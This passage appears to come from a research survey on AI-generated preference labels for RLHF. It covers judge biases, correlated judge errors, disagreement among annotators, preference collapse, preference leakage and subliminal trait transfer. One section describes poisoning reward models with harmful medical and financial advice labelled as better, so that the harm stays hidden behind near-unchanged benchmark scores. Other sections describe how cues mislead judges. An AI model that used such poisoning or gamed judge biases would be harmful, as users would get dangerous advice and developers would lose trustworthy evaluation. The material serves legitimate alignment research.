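The last two cues do not apply to a reward model that scores each response separately. Reward models that were accurate on the original pairs could still be misled by the cues. Two models built on Llama 3.1 were each right on about 83 percent of the original pairs, but the cues reversed 11.4 percent of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3 percent of the other's.

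Newer and more capable judges are generally less biased. In Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0 percent of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places, while successive MiniMax models changed only 11.7 to 14.7 percent. Sensitivity to a fixed piece of padding fell from 54.7 percent to about 13 percent. Across the eight judges in the main panel, accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with how often verdicts changed after a swap, although this comes from a single benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs.

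Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models from autumn 2026 and subtracted the verdicts that change when a judge sees the same prompt again. Swapping the order of the responses changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts from current language models beyond that background rate, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five current judges penalized them and often rejected the better answer when it was the padded one. Emotional tone and invented citations swayed current judges as much as older ones, though rejecting an answer with a fabricated source may be sound judgment.

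Developers who need millions of labels may prefer a cheaper kind of judge that Lukassen and colleagues also tested. Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, and the typical one costs 37 times less than a current language model used as a judge. Some old biases return in them. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 in 100 of the language model Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts, but 26 and 27 in 100 for two decision models built on it. Position bias reached 24 in 100 for one of the eight decision models. (Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels this bias but doubles the cost.)

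Counting changed verdicts understates a cue's effect when the judge's probability is used as the label or the reward. For several cues, including citations and emotional tone, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. That shift still changes the reward for a policy trained on the probability.

The measured size of a bias depends heavily on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges, but warns against generalising beyond its single benchmark and rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found style biases between 0.10 and 0.76, and length biases that differed between model families. In JudgeBiasBench's identity tests, one reward model switched away from 55 percent of its correct choices when the better response began with a statement of the writer's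 race. Some of this effect may come from adding an odd sentence, because JudgeBiasBench has no neutral control. Lukassen and colleagues included one, a note that the assistant was a software engineer, and found that it changed the decision models' verdicts about as often as notes about identity did.

### Why more judges help little

A majority vote among several judges has the same limit as an average over reward models, because some pairs mislead nearly every judge.

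Yang and colleagues use a formula that allows for this. Let p be a judge's average accuracy and q the chance that it is right about a particular pair, which varies from pair to pair. They assume that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1 and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two votes. When ρ is near 0, every pair is about equally hard. When ρ is near 1, the votes on a pair are almost all right or almost all wrong. The chance that at least two of three votes are right is

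3E[q²] − 2E[q³]

where E[q²] = p(ps + 1)/(s + 1) and E[q³] = E[q²] · (ps + 2)/(s + 2).

If a judge is right 70 percent of the time and ρ = 0.7, then s is 0.43, E[q²] is 0.637 and E[q³] is 0.603. The majority of three votes is then right 70.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent if the votes were independent. The table extends the calculation to larger juries.

| Votes | Independent errors | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.7 |
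|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.5% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.5% | 70.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

When Yang and colleagues sampled several votes from the same judge, the votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and above 0.94 for the Qwen3 models. Using five votes from Qwen3-1.7B instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. On the same benchmark, predictions that assumed independent errors differed from the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the formula above.

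Mixing different models lowers the correlation, but much of it remains. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at about 3.5 independent votes, with an average correlation of 0.21. At that correlation, the earlier formula for averaging several models gives nearly the same figure and a limit of 4.8 votes, however many judges the developer adds. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar dependence in how judges react to cues. Decision models and current language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

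These shared errors matter only if they reach the policy, and small ones may not. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared majority voting with a filter designed to allow for correlated errors. The error rates of the two resulting label sets differed by 4.4 percentage points, but 1.5-billion-parameter policies trained on them were equally accurate. When the researchers corrupted at least 20 percent of the labels, the policies separated good responses from bad ones less clearly.

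### When a narrow bias spreads to other subjects

A reward model's bias on one kind of question can also change its judgments on others. Earlier research found that language models trained on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, sometimes behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) tested whether this effect also occurs in reward models.

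They took two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, and trained each on 1,000 more. Every new pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice on one subject, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as better. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a toddler's first seizure, and the preferred answer says that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

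Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects. It did so 87.6 percent of the time after training on medical pairs and more than 95 percent of the time after training on financial ones. The model trained on medical pairs preferred harmful advice in 55 percent of pairs about relationships and in every pair about safety at home. Its score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 percent, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from its overall score.

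The same medical pairs changed language models less than reward models. Puri and Prakash applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B, which the reward model was built on, and measured which answer it gave a higher length-adjusted probability. Its preference for harmful answers rose from 24.8 to 66.8 percent. Qwen3-8B's preference rose from 22.5 to 30.0 percent, while the reward model built on it reached 91.5 percent. Probabilities and reward scores are different measures, so the gap only roughly indicates how much more vulnerable reward models are.

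The way a reward model computes its score may partly explain this. The model represents a response as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the score depends on the arrow's direction and length. In the original Llama-based model, the arrows for sound and harmful answers pointed 27.6 degrees apart. Training on harmful pairs reduced the angle to 3.5 degrees, so a further rotation of little more than one degree was enough to put the harmful answers ahead. Training on 1,000 harmless pairs that favoured politeness brought the arrows almost as close, but the model still preferred sound advice about 90 percent of the time. Training on any narrow set of pairs therefore seems to bring the arrows closer together, but whether the preference reverses seems to depend on what the pairs contain. It is not known whether the preference could reverse without the arrows moving closer.

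Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against the altered reward models, so the harm to a policy is an inference. Their additional training also used only wrong labels on one subject. A labelling model with a blind spot in medicine would normally supply many correct labels along with the wrong ones, and the experiment does not show how much the correct labels would limit the effect.

### Training against a known bias

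Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected pairs in which neither response had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original label. Further training on these examples lowered the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It also cut the average difference between how often models and people chose the version with the feature from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The models' preferences shifted when the data changed, which supports the view that those preferences came at least partly from the data.

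After the extra training, disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The reward models had already been choosing lists about as often as people did, so teaching them to avoid lists moved them away from human preferences.

Length poses the same problem, because longer answers are often more complete. The short answer to the tomato question would be better with a paragraph on how to test the soil, but not with one that repeated the diagnosis. A judge is therefore biased if it always rewards added text or always penalises it.

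Zhou and colleagues obtained larger reductions by training reward models to score the chosen response above several biased alternatives at once. The share of correct verdicts that the cues overturned fell from 33.3 to 12.2 percent for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 31.2 to 9.3 percent for one based on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on the original pairs, which had no added cues, fell by 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points. The training data and the test covered the same kinds of bias, and for features such as length and formatting, both placed the cue on the worse response. A model could therefore do well by learning to penalize the cues. This seems to have happened to some extent, since the Qwen-based model was right on 80.5 percent of the pairs with added cues but 75.5 percent of the originals.

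## Disagreement between people and the authority of their choices

Most experiments so far compare a model's labels with a single human choice on each pair, usually one annotator's or the majority's. Where people differ, the labels can often match that choice without showing how many people disagreed. Even a model that predicts every choice correctly may be a poor substitute for people if they were supposed to decide the question themselves.

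### Labels for a divided pair

Suppose 60 percent of gardeners prefer the short answer to the tomato question, A, and 40 percent prefer the magnesium answer, B. A labelling model is calibrated to people if its probabilities match the shares of people who choose each response, so a calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.60. The developer can keep that number as a soft label, draw a label at random with a 60 percent chance of A, or always record the more likely choice.

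Training on a soft label of 0.60 for A gives a difference in reward, d, of 0.41. Training on sampled labels gives the same value across many similar pairs, with some extra noise. If the developer instead records every such pair as a win for A, the loss becomes −log σ(d), which falls from 0.51 at d = 0.41 to 0.13 at d = 2 and 0.007 at d = 5. This loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as d increases.

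In DPO, where the policy is its own reward model, an unlimited gap means that the probability of B relative to A falls towards zero. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that this happens however strong the KL penalty is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a loss with a finite target:

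(h − 1/(2λ))²

Here h is the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 0.1, the target for h is 5. If A is marked as the chosen response in every label, h settles at 5 whether 60 or 99 percent of people prefer A. If the labels are instead sampled from a population in which 60 percent prefer A, training minimises 0.6(h − 5)² + 0.4(h + 5)², and h settles at 1. The finite target keeps h from growing without limit, but h can reflect the split in people's preferences only if the labels do.

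Judging labels by how often they agree with people favours labels that hide disagreement. If 60 percent of gardeners prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B, a label that always names A matches a randomly chosen gardener 60 percent of the time, while a label sampled in those proportions matches 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. Bai and colleagues restricted label probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which errs in the other direction by hiding agreement. This keeps the target difference in scores at or below 0.41, so a pair on which everyone agrees looks no more one-sided than the gardeners' 60–40 split.

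*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) presents a method for training on soft labels that consistently improved DPO and two related algorithms. The paper also observes that most datasets in RLHF research contain only highly confident pairs, although a less confident label may mean that both responses are good. Its soft labels came from language models, so the experiments tested how to use such labels, not whether they match the shares of people who prefer each response.

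### How well models detect a split

A 60 to 40 split between two answers could come from people who would be content with either, or from two groups with strong and opposite preferences. If the labels record only which answer each person chose, the two cases look the same, but ignoring the minority's preference does much more harm in the second.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses and indicated how strongly they preferred one. Excluding cases with only slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They strongly preferred opposite responses in 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2. The team traced most disagreements to taste or vague prompts. For example, one user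 asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in a response played a part in only 14 percent of the disagreements the team analysed in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2.

Reward models' scores barely reflected these splits. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the divided pairs by their small differences in reward, and did slightly worse than chance. A language model prompted to act as a judge picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the divided MultiPref pairs, compared with 73.1 percent of the pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people were divided (57.3 percent) than when they agreed (64.6 percent). When annotators disagreed over whether the assistant should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favored compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal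 18 percent.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of people's scores as well as the average. One version picked the preferred response as accurately as an ordinary reward model and was somewhat better than chance at detecting pairs on which people disagreed. But this kind of training needs several human judgments on each pair.

Asking a language model for the split avoids that cost, if the model knows the answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, warn that ordinary calibration is no guarantee. A model that is 100 percent sure that A is the majority's choice is perfectly calibrated about the majority, yet its probability contains no trace of the other 40 percent. They asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to estimate what share of annotators would give a particular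 label. On chatbot preferences, the correlation between the predicted and actual variance of human choices reached only 0.23 at best. Sampling ten answers and counting them was worse than asking for a percentage in 95 percent of comparisons on this measure, so sampled labels from a prompted judge may not reproduce human disagreement at all. (The random label reversals in AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators produced a human-like amount of disagreement, but spread it over every kind of pair.)

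Reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, did worse than ordinary chat models where people were most divided. They tended to assume that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. The reasoning models tested were DeepSeek-R1 models from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human annotations had about half the error of the best prompted model on the most divided chatbot pairs. But on ordinary pairs, their predictions barely correlated with where people split, so they may have just learned to guess near 50 percent.

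In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested one widely used reward model on 150 pairs of responses. Three annotators estimated how many of ten people would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. When the prompt asked for the best season of the year, for example, the model gave "fall" an 85 percent chance of being preferred to "summer". The team then drew ten judgments per training pair from Llama 3 70B and required a larger difference in reward where those judgments agreed. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed the same for prompts with one. Synthetic judgments can therefore recover a little of the variation in people's preferences, though here three annotators estimated that variation.

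### One reward for different people

A developer who fits a single reward to everyone loses some information, even if the labels record every disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that a reward fitted to the pooled choices of people with different preferences ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this rule can rank another option above one that would win every head-to-head vote.

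Suppose that 60 percent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons gives rewards of 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A. This is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But if the developer uses this reward model to label new pairs of the same kind and records only the winners, a second model trained on these labels learns to favour B over A without limit, even though 60 percent of people prefer A.

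Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose adding this information makes an answer 10 points better for the 20 percent of students who need it and 1 point worse for everyone else, because the answer is longer. The addition improves the answer by 1.2 points on average, but the longer answer loses pairwise comparisons by 80 to 20, and its fitted reward is 1.39 lower. A labelling model that predicted every student's choice correctly would produce the same result, because the choices do not record how much each student cares.

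### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that RLHF can distort the balance of opinion even when the reward represents people perfectly. The cause is the KL penalty, which ties the result to the starting policy. For two responses, the formula behind DPO gives

trained odds = starting odds × (odds among people)^(1/λ)

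When gardeners split 60 to 40, the odds among them are 1.5. The table shows how often the trained policy gives answer A when it must choose between the two answers.

| Starting policy gives A | After training, λ = 1 | After training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 14% | 86% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 98% |
| 90% of the time | 93% | 99.8% |

The policy reproduces the split only if λ = 1 and the starting policy gave both answers equal probability. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where one side almost disappears, "preference collapse". A small λ favours the majority, but at λ = 1 the starting policy can suppress the majority's answer just as easily, as the first row shows.

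When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from real starting models, one response was often vastly more probable than the other. They suspect this is because the responses differed in length, since every added word lowers a response's probability. This makes the result harder to interpret as a loss of opinions. Many differently worded responses can express the same view, so the relative probability of two responses doesn't measure the relative probability of the views they express.

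Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. The policy maximises the average of r − log π, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). For the gardeners, this produces a 60 to 40 split whatever the starting policy was. When the new reward was applied to all possible text, one small model produced gibberish, because almost every string of words is meaningless and the new term gives all of them some probability. The team therefore used it only for responses that were reasonably probable under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. The mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Because the mismatch was measured against the reward model, this improvement concerns only the second gap. If the labels had recorded only winners, the reward model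 would contain no split for the policy to match.

Whether an assistant should match the split is also debatable. If it cannot tell gardeners apart, always giving A pleases 60 percent of them, while giving A 60 percent of the time pleases 52 percent. Matching makes more sense when a user needs to know how opinion divides. Xiao and colleagues mention a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, whose decision might depend on whether its customers favor one dish 90 to 10 or the other 80 to 20.

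### Who loses when the majority wins

A labelling model that always sides with the majority could still treat social groups equally, if different people form the minority each time. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found roughly this pattern. They compared labels from three language models with those of individual annotators on four datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. When they divided annotators by gender, race and education, the models were at most about 5 percent more likely to agree with one group than another, and the favoured group changed between datasets. Disagreement among the annotators was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model would match a given annotator. As Brown and colleagues recognise, this is partly arithmetic, because when people split 60 to 40, no single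 label can match more than 60 percent of them.

Despite this result, the groups may still judge differently. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found that age and race strongly predicted ratings in several datasets, including the politeness and offensiveness data that Brown and colleagues used, but only weakly predicted them in a safety dataset. A model can agree equally often with two groups that differ if its labels fall midway between them. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-white annotators into one category, which could hide poor agreement with a smaller group. None of their tasks involved choosing between chatbot responses.

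In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a different loss, which occurs when people would accept several answers but the label keeps only one. They illustrate it with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia formed. In their experiment, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt and could accept any number of its three responses. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. The third response came first on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

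The 79 percent is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure is therefore good evidence that people readily accept more than one answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that distinct cultural viewpoints explain why, but the figure is not good evidence for that, and they rely on participants' written reasons instead. The study is small, and the team did not train a reward model. Still, many of these acceptable answers would have lost in a forced choice, and a labelling model trained on such choices would learn to score them lower.

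### Extension, evidence and authority

How much these losses matter depends on why a developer wanted human choices. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can exercise authority, as members of a public whose decision counts because of who they are.

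InstructGPT is an example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. If that is the aim, a labelling model is an improvement on contractors when it follows the designers' instructions more faithfully, and disagreement among annotators is mostly noise. The relevant test is how well the model's labels match the designers' own.

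A good enough predictor of people's choices can replace evidence from people. A model may be more accurate than an annotator about the correct dose of a medicine, in which case its agreement with annotators is the wrong thing to measure. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the label has to record the share of people on each side. Recording only the majority view loses information even when the model always predicts it correctly. Predictions also rest on people's past choices, so an old model's labels would miss a later change in opinion that new human labels would reveal.

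Accurate predictions of people's choices cannot give a model the authority to make those choices, just as a perfect election forecast does not elect anyone. In Coyne's account, annotators can acquire authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to follow their decisions. They can then settle a question on which reasonable people disagree without having to show that their answer is correct. Designers could use a model that predicted all their votes to learn what the public would probably choose, but the public would not have chosen it. People also could not change their minds after hearing the arguments and bind the designers to a result that nobody had predicted.

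Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different kinds of question because the same annotators cannot fill every role at once. The last column shows how this distinction applies to AI labels.

| Question | Role for annotators | Can a labelling model take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | Yes, if it follows the designers' wishes |
| Is its advice on a medicine's dose correct? | Evidence about facts | Yes, if it is at least as accurate |
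| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community | Yes, if it predicts how people divide |
| Should it take a stance on a political controversy? | Authority | It can forecast the decision but not make it |

In most existing pipelines, replacing the annotators with a model removes only an opportunity to involve the public, because preference labelling never had much authority to lose. OpenAI's 40 contractors were not a representative public, and Coyne accepts that nobody gains authority just by being an annotator. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, add that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per example or merge several judgments into one label. They cite an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. But the source of the labels still affects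 what a company can fairly claim. Coyne warns that designers who present annotators as independent, while keeping control themselves, can seem to pass on responsibility that remains theirs. A company runs the same risk if it describes a policy as aligned with human preferences when a model chose the labels.

Written principles could give the public some authority, because people who could never judge millions of pairs of responses can debate a page of principles. In the original form of Constitutional AI, the designers choose the principles, so they reflect the designers' judgment. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 variation, an outside group chosen because it is representative or has some other source of legitimacy decides on the principles, and the labelling model applies them.

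But applying a principle requires further decisions. A group that votes for "avoid offensive language" has not decided whether the assistant may quote an offensive song lyric, and the labelling model settles such questions each time it labels a pair. The labels have the group's authority only to the extent that the model applies the principles as the members intended, and the members can check this only by judging some of the cases themselves. They also need a rule for combining their votes on the principles. If 60 percent adopt a principle that the other 40 percent reject, the model will apply it to everyone.

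## Traits that pass from the judging model to the trained model

Two judging models can follow the same written instructions and still give different labels, because each has its own tendencies. Some come from pretraining, some favour models that resemble the judge, and some have no visible connection with the question. The labels can pass these tendencies to the trained model, along with the judge's estimate of what people want.

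### What pretraining leaves in a reward model

A reward model starts as a language model. Developers usually take one that can already follow instructions, replace its word-predicting output with one that returns a score, and train it on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the original model's values survive this training.

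The researchers used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gives a complete ranking without sampling. On that question, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

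The team tested ten leading reward models on 54 such questions, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. It used word lists from psychology to identify words about agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks are normally distributed, a rank drawn from the group with the higher average would exceed one drawn from the other group about 61 percent of the time. Both groups ranked communion words highly. On average, these words filled 5 of the top ten places for Gemma-based models and 3.7 for Llama-based ones. Agency words filled 2.3 places for Llama-based models and none for Gemma-based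 ones.

The underlying language models already differ in this way. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of these nouns as answers, and found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

The formula behind DPO links these probabilities to rewards. Solved for the reward, it gives the reward that would turn one model, π₁, into another, π₂:

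r(x, y) = λ log[π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, this reward is high for answers that are more likely under Llama than under Gemma. The raw ratio exaggerates differences in the probabilities of tokens that neither model would produce. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word with a probability of 10 percent under Gemma and 50 percent under Llama has a log ratio of only 1.6. The team therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the word 0.48 and the meaningless token 0.000003. With this weighting, "Freedom" ranked first among some 85,500 tokens on the question about the greatest thing, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of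 a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to be wider for larger models.

Preference data reduces the difference slowly. When the team trained reward models on the two bases with the same 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs before the two were close. That figure may not apply to other models, since reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one on each base, still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's language ability, which may have preserved its values too.

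If a developer relabels pairs with an existing reward model, the values of that model's base model enter the labels and become part of the first gap. The new reward model starts with the values of its own base model, which add to the second gap. More labels would weaken those starting values but also train the new model more thoroughly on the old model's values. How much this changes an assistant's replies is unknown, because Christian and colleagues used the reward models only to score words and did not train policies against them.

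### Judges and the models that learned from them

A judge may also favour a model that learned from it or from a closely related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this effect its name and defines three relations between the judge and the model that generates the training data. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

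In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral 7B learned from each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other. For each copy, let a be its win rate according to the judge it learned from, and b its win rate according to the other judge. The leakage score is

(a − b)/(a + b)

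averaged over the two copies in a pair. If each judge prefers its own student in 62 percent of comparisons, then a is 62, b is 38 and the score is 24 percent. The table gives the scores for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
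| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the favouritism was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. But it did not appear in every pairing. The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was about zero.

These students had copied the generator's answers. In a test closer to AI feedback, the generators only labelled pairs of responses, and the students learned from the labels by DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2 percent, equivalent to each judge preferring its own student in 52.6 percent of comparisons. Labels apparently transmit a judge's preferences much more weakly than its text does. The score compares judges only with each other, so it doesn't measure which judge agrees more with people.

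The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. They were right 30 to 53 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written a response was correct 82.4 percent of the time, so the students' writing does contain recognisable habits. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage score between the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, which suggests that about half of the favouritism depended on style.

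Earlier studies had found a more direct favouritism, egocentric bias, in which a judge favours its own answers. Li and colleagues compared the two effects on public leaderboards. The GPT-4 model that served as judge on AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked one place higher there than on LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which the paper treats as GPT-4's students, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. The comparison covered only four models, so these differences could have other causes. A labelling model with egocentric bias would mislabel some pairs by choosing its own answer over a better one written by a person.

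### Labels on lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no apparent connection with it. This makes it harder to notice than a judge's taste for a certain style, which a careful reader might spot. In the usual demonstration, a teacher model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists then names cats as its favourite animal more often. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, credit a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues with the discovery.

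In that demonstration, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. A judge writes none of the training text, so the labels would have to carry the trait. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, using one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the student and another as the judge. The student, given no special instruction, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge calculated how probable each continuation was under an instruction to love a certain animal and under a neutral instruction. The continuation whose log probability rose most under the animal instruction became the chosen response, and the one whose log probability rose least became the rejected response. The student was then trained on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO.

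The experiment used two students as controls. One learned from a judge given only the neutral instruction, and the other learned from the animal lover's pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels carry the preference, swapping them should push the student away from the animal. The team then asked the students 50 multiple-choice questions about favourite animals and recorded the probability of each option. The table shows shifts relative to the neutral control, measured on the paper's own preference scale.

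| Animal | Shift with the judge's labels | Shift with swapped labels | Questions on which the judge's labels led to a higher probability than swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 52% |

The preferences for cats and lions passed through the labels, but the one for pandas hardly did. Magistrali and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's preference for pandas was weaker to begin with. They tested only stated preferences among five animals.

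This judge could convey more information than an ordinary labelling model. It picked the best and worst of five sequences, which allows 20 outcomes, or up to 4.3 bits per prompt, whereas a choice between a fixed pair conveys at most 1 bit. Subtracting the neutral score also removed most of what the judge would have preferred without the animal instruction. In a more realistic version, the judge saw two sequences and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences". Transfer mostly failed in this version, and the student trained on the judge's labels gave the animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels on only 0, 12 and 34 percent of questions for the three animals. When the judge's bias came from fine-tuning as well as the instruction, the figure was higher for lions (84 percent) and pandas (62 percent), but not for cats (2 percent).

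The team also ran a second round, in which the trained student wrote new sequences for the same judge. The effect weakened with DPO and grew with plain fine-tuning on the chosen sequences, but for cats and lions it was still much smaller with fine-tuning than with DPO.

### Scores in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score as the reward, without subtracting a neutral score. The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, each wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a copy of the same model acted as judge. An instruction or fine-tuning gave the judge a favourite animal. It scored each list by the log probability it assigned to the text.

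The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares eight attempts at the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. A student changes during this training for many reasons unrelated to the judge's favorite animal, so Kim and Choi paired each run with an otherwise identical run whose judge preferred a different animal, such as tigers instead of elephants. The difference between the two runs isolates the effect of the judge's preference.

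The researchers tested 48 designs, covering every combination of two students, two ways of creating the preference, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. They excluded two designs because the student wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount, and one more narrowly missed the threshold. In those 18 designs, the relative probability of the two animal names differed between the paired runs by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.18. In two designs, the researchers also tried giving both runs the average of the two judges' scores. The transfer disappeared, although the students moved as far from their starting points as before.

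An approximation for the first training step explains why a transfer may fail:

change in preference ∝ Σ d(c) · k(c)

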